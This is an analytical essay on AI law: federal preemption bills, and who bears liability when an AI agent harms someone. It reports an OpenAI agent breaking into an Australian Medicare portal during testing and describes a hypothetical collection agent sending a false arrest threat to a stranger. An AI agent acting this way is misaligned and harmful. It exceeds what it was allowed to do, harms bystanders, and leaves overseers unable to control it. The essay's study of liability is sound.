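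The federal duties might also be weaker than they look. Bullock points out that the draft would penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor but does not clearly require it to act on the auditor's findings. Section 121 has no delayed start, so states would lose their authority as soon as the bill became law, but the Commerce Department would then have 60 days to set up CAISI in its new form and another three months to appoint a director. Auditors could not get licenses until the agency was ready to issue them.

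According to DLA Piper, the draft's main federal duties would end after three years, at the same time as its bar on state laws. If Congress renewed neither, states could regulate again, but with laws they had been unable to enforce or improve since 2026. The draft does not tie the two together, so Congress could also renew only the bar, in which case no specific rules on developing frontier models would be in force.

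Bullock argues from history that Congress has never divided authority over an important new technology in a single early decision. Cities first regulated electric power, and states began taking over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales. Congress barred states from regulating airline prices and routes in 1978, when both levels of government had decades of experience. A law assigning responsibility for airport noise a few years after the first flight would have been written before modern airports existed.

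He therefore recommends that Congress displace state laws only on the subjects it has chosen to regulate. A federal law on safety plans and incident reports would displace only state laws on those subjects. This would solve the problem of the small image model, because the state could regulate its training until Congress did. Developers could reasonably object that they would face a new state rule every time they trained a model for a purpose Congress had not considered.

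### The Senate draft and the new Congress

In July 2026 Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. Trahan is a cosponsor. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger House draft. The bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

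The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts two other Senate proposals. Marsha Blackburn's bill openly calls for one national standard, while Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's would have federal agencies help develop voluntary best practices. The foundation thinks even the voluntary approach could displace state law by implication, but that seems doubtful because the practices would not be binding.

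By mid-September, Senate negotiators had a draft with much stronger federal powers. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The House draft has no comparable licensing power over models. The Senate version would give the public more protection in return for the loss of state authority, but it might also take more authority from the states. If it overrode laws on use as well as development, it would abandon the division that the House sponsors had negotiated. The White House may object to the new duties, since Axios described it in June as skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

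All of these proposals have until January 3, 2027, when the Congress elected in the November 3 midterms convenes. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The FRONTIER Act had been formally introduced by July, when the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft. The Senate text was also a draft in September. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so in late 2025 Republicans needed the support of at least seven Democrats. Colorado's law starts to apply on January 1, 2027.

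## What falls between developer and deployer when an AI agent acts

An AI agent can harm someone without being told to. The business that used the agent is usually the easiest party to hold responsible, and one view is that existing law needs to do little more than hold that business responsible. But the law is less certain when the victim is a stranger, when an offense requires intent, or when the user is a consumer. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, OpenAI apologized, but it was unclear whether the company had broken any law.

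### A false threat to a stranger

Suppose a plumbing company with four employees has customers who are late paying their bills. Its owner subscribes to an AI agent, connects it to the company's email and accounts, and tells it to collect the money. One customer, who owes $1,800 for a new boiler, has moved away. The agent searches online, finds another woman with the same name, and emails her that the police will arrest her on Friday unless she pays.

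Nobody asked the agent to threaten anyone. The woman owes nothing, but she pays a lawyer $900, loses $400 in wages and sleeps badly for weeks.

Three businesses contributed to the email. A model developer trained the language model, an agent company built the collection product on top of it, and the plumbing company used the product.

| Party | Duty concerning the threat | Power to prevent it | Knowledge of it | Ability to pay |
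|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No specific one; perhaps a general duty of care | Could train the model to avoid false threats | None at the time, though it may hold logs | Good |
| Agent company | A general duty of care; product liability if a court treats the agent as a product | Could require approval before the agent writes to a new address | None at the time, though its logs probably contain the email | Uncertain if it is a start-up |
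| Plumbing company | To collect debts lawfully | Could read messages before they go out | None, though the email is in its sent folder | Limited, unless its insurance covers the claim |
| The woman | None | None | Has the email, but not the reason for it | Bears the cost unless she wins a claim |

The agent company could probably have prevented the threat most easily. If its product had held every message to a new address until the owner approved it, the owner would have needed only a few seconds to notice the threat. The model developer would have had more trouble preventing it, because some warnings in collection letters are lawful, and a model that refused to mention legal action at all would be useless for this work. The developer also had no way to know who owed the plumber money.

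Even the plumbing company's duty is unclear. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits false threats of arrest and protects people wrongly accused of owing money, but it mainly covers businesses that collect debts for others. It generally leaves out a company that collects its own debts in its own name. The act could have applied to the plumbing company if the agent had signed the email with the name of an invented collection agency, so whether the woman could use the act might depend on a signature that no human chose.

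### The case for relying on existing law

Businesses have long acted through other people and through machines. If a clerk at the plumbing company had sent the same email, the company would probably be vicariously liable, even if the owner had never approved it. If an ordinary billing program had sent a demand to the wrong address, the company could hardly blame the program in court. On this view, an AI agent is one more machine. It has no money and no legal existence, so responsibility has to rest with a person or a company. The obvious candidate is the business that deployed the agent, because it profits from the agent and can buy insurance.

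This approach also gives businesses good incentives. A plumber who expects to pay for an agent's mistakes will look for a reliable product and ask its seller for better terms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, describes negligence law as already giving companies a financial reason to test and monitor their systems. Special rules for AI could do harm if companies took them as a sign that ordinary law had not applied before.

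A small Canadian case supports this position. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said travelers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

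Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. A news report quoted by the California committee attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the tribunal used it to summarize an argument that Air Canada never explained. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including both fixed pages and the chatbot's answers.

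The lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the tribunal's decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The decision settles less than its fame suggests. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling him a service, but the plumbing company has no such relationship with the woman it threatened. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. The airline offered no evidence about the kind of chatbot it used, and the decision did not consider the chatbot's developer. The legal scholar Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem superficially.

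### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has put part of this position into a statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defense that the AI acted on its own.

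The law covers all three businesses in the plumbing example, so none of them could avoid liability by blaming the software. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban on this defense as narrow but targeted. The ban may change few results, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defense. The woman must still prove every part of her claim.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would keep out any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about what caused the harm. The enacted law expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. That is fair to a defendant who did nothing wrong, but it also lets the plumbing company rephrase the forbidden argument. Although the company cannot plead that the agent acted on its own, it can still argue that nobody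 could have foreseen that the agent would threaten a stranger with arrest.

Each business can also blame the others under the law. Suppose a jury finds two of them liable for negligence and awards the woman $1,300 for her expenses and $10,000 for her distress. It assigns 70 percent of the fault to the plumbing company and 30 percent to the agent company. California generally makes each negligent defendant liable for all the economic losses but only for its own share of the damages for distress. If the plumbing company has no money, the woman can collect $1,300 for her expenses and $3,000 for her distress from the agent company, and she loses the other $7,000.

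Her negligence claim might fail before that point, because courts often restrict such claims for distress without physical injury. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress would avoid those restrictions, but she would have to show that a person acted intentionally or recklessly.

### Rules that require intent

Extortion laws typically punish a person who makes a threat with the intent to obtain money or property. The email would be strong evidence of that intent if the owner had written it. But the owner wanted only lawful collection, the two developers had never heard of the woman, and software cannot have intent under the law. A court could decide that the email was a serious threat and still convict no one of extortion.

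In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge an AI program's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind the program to those standards. The law already presumes in some settings that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions. A court could apply the same presumption to the arrest threat, without looking for a state of mind inside the model. Ayres and Balkin also argue that replacing a human agent with software should not lower the standard of care that anyone faces.

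Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation suits, because they must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule exists so that people are not too afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin reason that a program has no such fear, so a company should not benefit from the rule when its program outputs a false claim that a politician committed a crime. They compare the program to a defectively designed product that several companies in a chain of production could have made safer.

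Their argument answers the claim that no human intent means no liability, at least as to what the law should be. It does not establish which company took too little care. The plumbing company, the agent company and the model developer could each point to reasonable precautions, and the woman would still have received the threat. Critics might also object that a company could hesitate to offer a useful program if it had to pay for false statements that a human could make without liability.

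Objective standards are harder to defend in criminal law. Imprisoning the plumber for an email they neither wrote nor expected would be unjust, even if a court could presume that whoever sent it meant to frighten the woman. A fine for failing to supervise the agent would be easier to justify, but it would punish a different and less serious wrong.

Intent is less of a problem in vehicle law because most traffic rules are about conduct. A driver who runs a red light has broken the law whether or not they saw it, so a legislature can apply the rule to software without deciding what software intends. Britain's definition of a traffic infraction does this for automated cars. The rules on threats, fraud and unauthorized access to computers are harder to adapt, because intent often separates a crime from an accident.

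### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research spending on medicines in Australia. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The portal was separate from the systems that hold patients' records, and the government found no evidence that the agent had reached those records.

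OpenAI had developed the model and was also running the agent. There was no customer who had given careless instructions or second company that had built the product. If the main problem with AI agents were that developers and deployers blame each other, this should have been an easy case.

OpenAI still took almost three months to tell the Australian government. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counted 54 days from the breach until OpenAI discovered it and another 30 until the company sent notice. OpenAI had the records of what its agent had done, but its security team found the breach only in a later review covering billions of test and training runs. A company can therefore have evidence of a breach without knowing that it occurred.

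OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Stone criticizes this choice because the company had lobbyists with direct contacts in government. The inbox was a normal place for an outsider to report a weakness, but OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own agent, so it had good reason to telephone someone as well. The government was responsible for some of the later delay. Services Australia did not see the email for about a day and a half, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

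Several people asked whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Australia's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorized access to restricted data, but prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an analysis of similar incidents by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore. Intent could be difficult to prove if a model acted outside its parameters. OpenAI maintained that its models had taken actions it did not intend.

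In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". A prosecutor would have to attribute knowledge or intent to the company, although the agent could have neither. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought Australia should prosecute anyway. He argued that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet.

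Walsh's point would support a claim that OpenAI was careless, but carelessness is not enough for an offense that requires intent. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over it, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

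OpenAI has instead answered to politicians and the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and OpenAI published an apology in September. On October 6 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

Albanese called the direct effects minor, but Services Australia had to confirm the weakness, repair the portal and investigate what the agent had done. Stone asked what this had cost, and nobody could tell him. Like the woman in the plumbing example, Services Australia had never chosen to use the agent and needed the agent's operator to explain what had happened.

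In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. One was to consider an offense for a model developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent the model's harmful conduct, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also plans to require AI companies to report such incidents quickly. American regulators already required companies to report crashes, so Cruise paid penalties for incomplete and false reports.

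As described, the proposed offense would apply to the company that developed the model. That suits the Medicare breach, where the developer also ran the agent. In the plumbing example, the offense would not cover the plumber or the agent company, which could most easily have stopped the email.

### What developers can foresee

A model developer may have thousands of business customers, which have customers of their own. The developer cannot predict that one of these businesses will sell a debt-collection tool to a plumber, or that the tool will confuse two women with the same name. A court that required the developer to foresee events in that much detail would excuse it almost every time.

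But courts do not usually require a defendant to foresee every detail. In *Larsen v. General Motors*, the manufacturer only had to be able to foresee collisions in general. A model developer can likewise foresee that some agents with access to email will send messages they should not, even if it cannot foresee the boiler case.

As incidents accumulate, it becomes easier to prove that a developer could have foreseen unauthorized conduct by its agent. Information Age reported that by late September 2026 OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organizations about harmful activity by its models. After that, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that such conduct was a surprise. A new agent company with ten customers might have a better argument, even if its product were equally dangerous.

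Cars also end up in unexpected situations, but they do fewer kinds of work. Engineers can list situations involving school buses, floods and construction zones and test a car in each. A general-purpose agent might collect debts and order plumbing parts on the same day, and the same words might be a false threat in one message and an accurate legal warning in another.

### What deployers can inspect

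The plumbing company could read the agent's emails, but it could not examine the model or its training data. It also could not easily test the agent on fictional debtors. It would have to rely on what the agent company and the model developer disclosed.

The companies behind AI agents often disclose little about safety testing. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Leon Staufer and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 prominent agents. They found no published results of internal safety testing for 25 of them and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

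| Public information in the index | Agents with it | Agents without it |
|---|---|---|
| Results of internal safety testing, all 30 agents | 5 | 25 |
| Testing by an outside party, all 30 agents | 7 | 23 |
| Safety evaluation of the agent itself, 13 most autonomous agents | 4 | 9 |

The index measures what companies publish, so it does not show that the other companies failed to test their agents. Some may give their results privately to large customers. The index also describes agents as they were at the end of 2025, and disclosure may have improved since. But a plumber with four employees cannot make a developer share private test results, so public information matters most to small deployers.

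An evaluation of the model is only a partial substitute. It may show that the model usually refuses to write threats in a conversation, but it cannot show what happens after the agent company has added its own instructions, a people-search tool and permission to send email without asking. McGee could not inspect Autopilot's software either, but Tesla had built both the car and the driving system and could test them together. With the collection agent, the model developer can test only its own part, unless the agent company shares the rest.

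### Updates after deployment

Suppose the agent had written polite reminders for six months, then sent the threat the day after the model developer released an update that made the model more persistent. The plumbing company had changed nothing and might not have known about the update. The agent company might have known about it but tested only whether its customers were recovering more money.

Automated cars receive updates too, and Waymo's have sometimes corrected faults and sometimes failed to. But Waymo controls the driving software, the cars and the service, so it can test an update on all of them before release. The model developer in the plumbing example may be updating a component used in thousands of products it has never seen.

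Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An update to one of these models could change many companies' agents at once. An agent company could reduce the risk by keeping the old version until it had tested the new one, but only while the model developer still offered the old one.

### Several agents from different companies

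The plumbing company might use three agents instead of one. An accounting agent from one company marks the bill as overdue. A search agent from another company returns the wrong woman's address with a warning that the match is uncertain. The collection agent ignores the warning and writes the threat. Each seller could argue that another seller's agent caused the harm, and the plumber would have to compare three sets of records to find out which one did.

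A division between the companies can cause trouble even with a single agent. Sparke Helmore writes that in July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its model had compromised other organizations' systems from a partner's testing environment, following a misunderstanding about whether the environment had internet access. Anthropic supplied the model and the partner supplied the environment, so preventing the incidents depended on both having the same information about that access.

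Two automated cars from different developers could also collide, but they share a road with fixed rules, and the wreckage, police report and vehicle data all relate to one place and time. Cars also don't ordinarily delegate tasks to each other. They therefore raise the problem of shared fault but little of the problem of delegation, in which one company's agent acts on another's mistake and passes the result to a third.

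### Freely downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, so the agent company could run the model without ever contacting its developer. The developer would then have no logs of the threat, no contract with the agent company and no way to correct the copy. The agent company could also train the model further and remove any safeguards it had.

It seems unfair to hold the developer responsible for changes it could not see. But if the original model readily produced false threats, publishing it without safeguards would also be the developer's choice. The EU AI Act exempts many openly licensed models from some documentation duties, although not the most capable ones. A company that builds an agent on such a model may therefore be freer to inspect it than the plumber is, but have fewer documents to explain what it finds.

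Car owners modify their vehicles too, and a manufacturer may escape liability if an owner's changes caused a crash. But state registration records help manufacturers find the owners of recalled vehicles, and no similar register exists for copies of a downloadable model. A developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but cannot find or disable old copies on other people's computers.

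### Harm across borders

The woman might live in Canada, while the plumbing company is in Ohio and the agent company is in Ireland. She would have to find out which country's courts could hear her claim and whether a judgment there could be enforced against a business in another country. She would probably drop a claim for $1,300 in expenses.

A national government has more options, but Australia had similar problems. OpenAI held most of the evidence about its agent, and Sparke Helmore warned that investigators of cross-border incidents could face jurisdictional problems and delays. Australia can require companies to report future incidents as a condition of operating there. It has less influence over a developer that does no business in Australia but whose agent can still reach an Australian website.

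This problem is much smaller with cars. A foreign company may have written the driving software, but the crash happens on a local road and police can examine the vehicle. The state can require insurance before the car drives there. An agent can send an email to another country without passing any similar check.

### Consumers as deployers

With a personal agent, an ordinary consumer takes the place of the plumbing company. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things on its own initiative, through the accounts its user connects. Meta offers a competing agent, Muse, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse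 agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

Suppose a man asks his personal agent to recover $200 that he lent to a friend, and the agent sends an arrest threat to a stranger with the same name. He is not a deployer under the EU AI Act, whose definition excludes personal use. The company behind the agent still has a provider's duties, but no business between them has a duty to monitor the agent or report problems. Excluding consumers is sensible, since few could do a deployer's paperwork, but the act does not give that work to anyone else.

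California's AB 316 applies to the man because he "used" the agent, so he could not defend himself by arguing that it had acted autonomously. The stranger would still have to prove that he was careless, and he might reasonably reply that he had bought a popular product from a large company and given it an ordinary instruction. He could have checked every message before it went out, but he would have lost much of the agent's benefit, and people who supervise reliable automation tend to stop paying attention.

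Car buyers, like people who use AI agents, depend on a company's engineering, but they must usually get a license, register the car and buy insurance before driving. A stranger injured by the car can therefore trace it to a named person and often collect from an insurer. None of those requirements applies to a person who connects an agent to an email account. If the agent harms a stranger and its user has no money, the stranger's best hope is a claim against the company that supplied the agent, which probably holds the records needed to prove the claim.

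## Ways to assign responsibility for an AI agent's conduct

Lawmakers can make the deployer pay for an AI agent's harm, make the developer pay, or let the victim collect from either. The best choice depends mostly on who could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost and who can afford to pay for it. Insurance, licensing and agents that refuse illegal acts could help where lawsuits work badly. But all of these rules are hard to enforce if nobody can trace the agent or find out what it did.

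### How liability affects spending on safety

Suppose an AI agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a harm that costs $1,000,000. For $3,000 a year, its developer could add a safeguard that lowers the chance to 0.5 percent. The expected harm, which is the cost multiplied by the probability, would fall from $10,000 to $5,000 a year. The safeguard is worthwhile for society because it prevents $5,000 in expected harm for $3,000.

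The safeguard may not be worthwhile for the developer. If the developer expects to pay 33 percent of any damages, which was Tesla's share in *Benavides*, the safeguard saves it only $1,650, so it would lose $1,350 by buying the safeguard. It would have to expect to pay at least 60 percent of the damages to break even.

Full liability solves this problem, because the developer would save the whole $5,000. A negligence rule can also solve it if the court knows that the safeguard existed, what it cost and how well it worked, because the court would then find the developer careless for leaving it out. A developer with the safeguard would owe nothing, while one without it would owe $10,000 a year on average. But if only one victim in four could prove all this, the average would drop to $2,500, and the developer would save money by leaving the safeguard out.

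A contract could also lead the developer to add the safeguard. The deployer, which expects to pay the other 67 percent, would save $3,350 as a result. It could pay the developer $2,000 toward the cost, and both would still gain. However, the deployer would need a way to check that the developer had added the safeguard, and legal fees of more than $2,000 would exceed their combined gain.

If only the deployer can prevent the harm, perhaps by paying an employee $3,000 a year to check the agent's messages, full developer liability would give the deployer no financial reason to do so. The table shows what the party that can prevent the harm gains or loses by spending the $3,000.

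| Rule | Developer can prevent the harm | Deployer can prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays 33 percent, deployer 67 percent | Loses $1,350 | Gains $350 |
| Developer pays everything | Gains $2,000 | Loses $3,000 |
| Deployer pays everything | Loses $3,000 | Gains $2,000 |
| Negligence rule with an informed court | Gains $7,000 | Gains $7,000 |
| 33/67 split, with $2,000 from the deployer toward the safeguard | Gains $650 | No contract needed |

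These figures hold only if each party can pay the full judgment. A deployer with $100,000 can't lose more than that, so checking the messages would save it just $500 a year.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), recommends assigning liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to pay for harm afterward. A court could look at who had the safety test results, who could change the agent and who could pay damages.

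### Vicarious liability for the deployer

Under vicarious liability, the deployer would pay for an agent's wrong as an employer pays for an employee's. The deployer would have to choose a suitable agent, limit what it can do and supervise it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes vicarious liability from negligent hiring and negligent supervision, which depend on the employer's own carelessness. Under vicarious liability, the woman who received the false arrest threat would not have to prove that the plumber should have read the email.

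The traditional rule has a serious flaw when the worker is software. Courts often ask how much control the employer had, so a plumber might escape liability for an AI agent's messages by not checking them. Kolt cites a warning that this would reward businesses for failing to control their agents. A legislature could avoid the problem by making a business liable for any agent it uses in its work, however loosely it supervises the agent.

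That change would not help a deployer fix a fault in the model, or give a small company the money to pay. It works best where the deployer has real choices about what the agent does.

### Strict liability for the developer

Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers of the most advanced AI should pay for the harm it causes even if they took reasonable care. He compares their work to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already applies this rule, called strict liability, to such activities because they are uncommon and can endanger other people even when done carefully. A developer would have to decide before release how much to spend on safety, knowing that it would pay for any harm its AI caused. The victim would not have to identify a safeguard that the developer had failed to use.

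Developers could reasonably complain that they would pay for harm only a deployer could have prevented. The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 8052* (2026) addresses this by limiting strict liability to cases where the harm did not result from the intent or negligence of the user, or of a company that modified the system. The agent's conduct must also be something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it.

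In the plumbing example, the model developer would pay if both the plumber and the agent company had been careful. If the agent company had carelessly let the agent write to strangers without approval, the woman would have to sue that company instead. The bill also presumes that the AI had the required state of mind if a human acting the same way would have had it, so the model developer could not defeat her claim by pointing out that software has no intentions.

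In return, the bill would give developers a complete defense, even against existing common-law claims, if they proved that their AI had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. Some victims could therefore lose claims they have today.

Weil is especially concerned about harms too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes charging developers for that risk through punitive damages before a catastrophe happens. For example, if a lapse led an agent to cause $1 million in damage and also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage, a court might add $5 million to the award.

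If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the right addition to damages would be $50 million, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. A rough estimate might still be better than charging nothing. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, acknowledges that his recommendations are much more controversial than his account of current law. He defends them by arguing that the present system greatly limits punitive damages, so developers have too little reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

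### Joint liability and a later claim between companies

With full joint liability, the woman in the plumbing example could collect all $11,300 in damages from the agent company, which would then have to recover the plumbing company's 70 percent share, $7,910, from that company. Under California's usual rule, she would lose $7,000 if the plumbing company had no money.

This protects victims better than it improves safety. If a developer pays all the damages but later recovers 67 percent from the deployer, the $3,000 safeguard again saves it only $1,650. The developer has a stronger incentive only when it expects the deployer to be unable to pay.

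The reason to make an agent company pay the whole bill when it was 30 percent at fault is that the victim would otherwise bear the loss. This may seem unfair to the company, but it at least chose to do business with the plumber and could have required him to carry insurance.

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) combines joint liability with a duty of reasonable care. A deployer that materially and substantially changed an AI product would be liable as a developer. Developers and deployers could be jointly liable, but a deployer could reduce what it owed by proving that another company's breach had caused part of the harm. The bill does not count a business with fewer than 20 employees as a deployer, so the plumbing company would not be one.

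The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would also set separate rules for developers and deployers. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, a court could hold a deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the developer could pay and was already in the case, the deployer could have the claim against it dismissed, unless the deployer was liable for its own conduct.

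The bill would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A large developer could not use such terms to leave a small deployer with most of the cost, though the two could presumably still agree to share the cost of a safeguard.

### Compulsory insurance

Under compulsory insurance, the deployer or developer would pay premiums and the insurer would pay the victim, even when the responsible company had little money of its own. In the first example, an insurer whose premium equaled the expected loss would charge $10,000 a year without the safeguard and $5,000 with it, so a developer required to insure would buy the $3,000 safeguard.

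But the insurer has to know how much the safeguard reduces the risk. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers have few past claims to base prices on. One faulty model could also cause losses at many companies at once, whereas car crashes are mostly separate events. Requiring insurance could therefore amount to banning agents that insurers refuse to cover.

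A legislature could reduce that danger by requiring insurance for only a few risky uses at first and capping the amount of coverage it requires, as states do with car insurance. Voluntary policies already exist. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* describes separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

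Other insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. In July it was unclear how many insurers would use these exclusions. A policy that does not mention AI may cover the risk by default.

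Cyber insurance may not cover losses caused by an AI agent. Most cyber policies are designed for security breaches, such as an employee stealing data, but an agent can cause a loss while using access that its owner deliberately gave it. According to Claims Journal, insurers are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI instead of excluding it.

Some companies want to supervise AI agents as well as insure them. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million, plans to monitor all of a client's agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If this works, a small deployer could buy supervision it could not provide itself.

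### Agents built to refuse illegal acts

The other approaches mostly give people reasons to control an agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents should also refuse illegal instructions and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. The developer would pay to build and test this behavior before release. An agent that followed debt collection and extortion laws would have looked for another way to recover the plumber's money.

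O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on agents themselves and require people to design agents that obey them. To enforce this, lawmakers could, for example, impose a duty of reasonable care on developers or hold deployers strictly liable for using an agent that was not built to follow the law. They could also let people cancel bad contracts that such an agent tricked them into.

Law is often unclear, so an overcautious agent might refuse lawful work as well as illegal acts. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can already read and reason about laws with some reliability. An agent could start with the most important laws and predict how a court would rule in doubtful cases, but it would have to do so without assuming that it could bribe the judge or hide the evidence. Predicting rulings still fails for rules that rarely reach a court.

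*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when one person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. An agent could obey every current law and still contribute to such harm, so legislators might need to write new laws.

A legal duty also does not guarantee that an agent will obey. If the design failed, victims would still need someone to compensate them. O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to liability. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

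### A licensed operator

Britain will require each self-driving car to have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. A similar law for AI agents could require an agent to have a licensed operator before it moves money or sends legal demands without human approval. The operator would pay penalties and compensate victims. To get its license, it would have to show that it could monitor and stop its agents, keep records of their actions and pay for any harm they cause.

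In the plumbing example, the agent company would be the natural operator. The plumber would not need a license, just as a robotaxi passenger does not. After the threat, a regulator could suspend the agent's permission to send demands without proving that anyone intended the threat, much as California kept Waymo off its freeways.

Licensing agents would be harder than licensing cars because agents do too many kinds of work for a single exam to cover. An expensive approval process might also keep small companies out. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss requiring developers to prove their agents are safe before release, but warn that a poorly designed system could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty. They are most confident about testing agents for government jobs and are unsure what to require of private companies.

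Lawmakers could answer part of this objection by licensing particular powers, such as making payments, instead of every agent. They could also begin with a lighter rule. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents obey them.

### Agent identification and incident reporting

The woman who received the threat had an email but no reliable way to tell which agent wrote it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, an ID that other people and systems could use to look up relevant information. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most useful where an AI system makes payments or contacts real people.

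An ID in the email could have led the woman to the agent company. The company could also use the ID to stop the agent that sent the threat without shutting down every customer's agent, a use that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes. But criminals might steal IDs or use them to find agents worth attacking.

Once someone has identified the agent, its records can help show what went wrong. Kolt supports logging and real-time monitoring, and points out that developers can make agents record their actions automatically, which is harder with human workers. But the written reasoning in those records may not accurately reflect how the agent reached a decision.

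Developers and deployers would pay for this work, and their customers might object to constant surveillance. License plates are a possible model for a compromise, since they let police trace a car without showing the owner's name to everyone on the road. An agent's ID could likewise hide its user's identity unless an investigator had good reason to ask for it.

Incident reporting would let regulators compare failures across companies. But a duty to report only known incidents would give companies a reason not to look for them. A reporting law would also need to require companies to review their logs, to prevent delays like OpenAI's in finding the Medicare breach.

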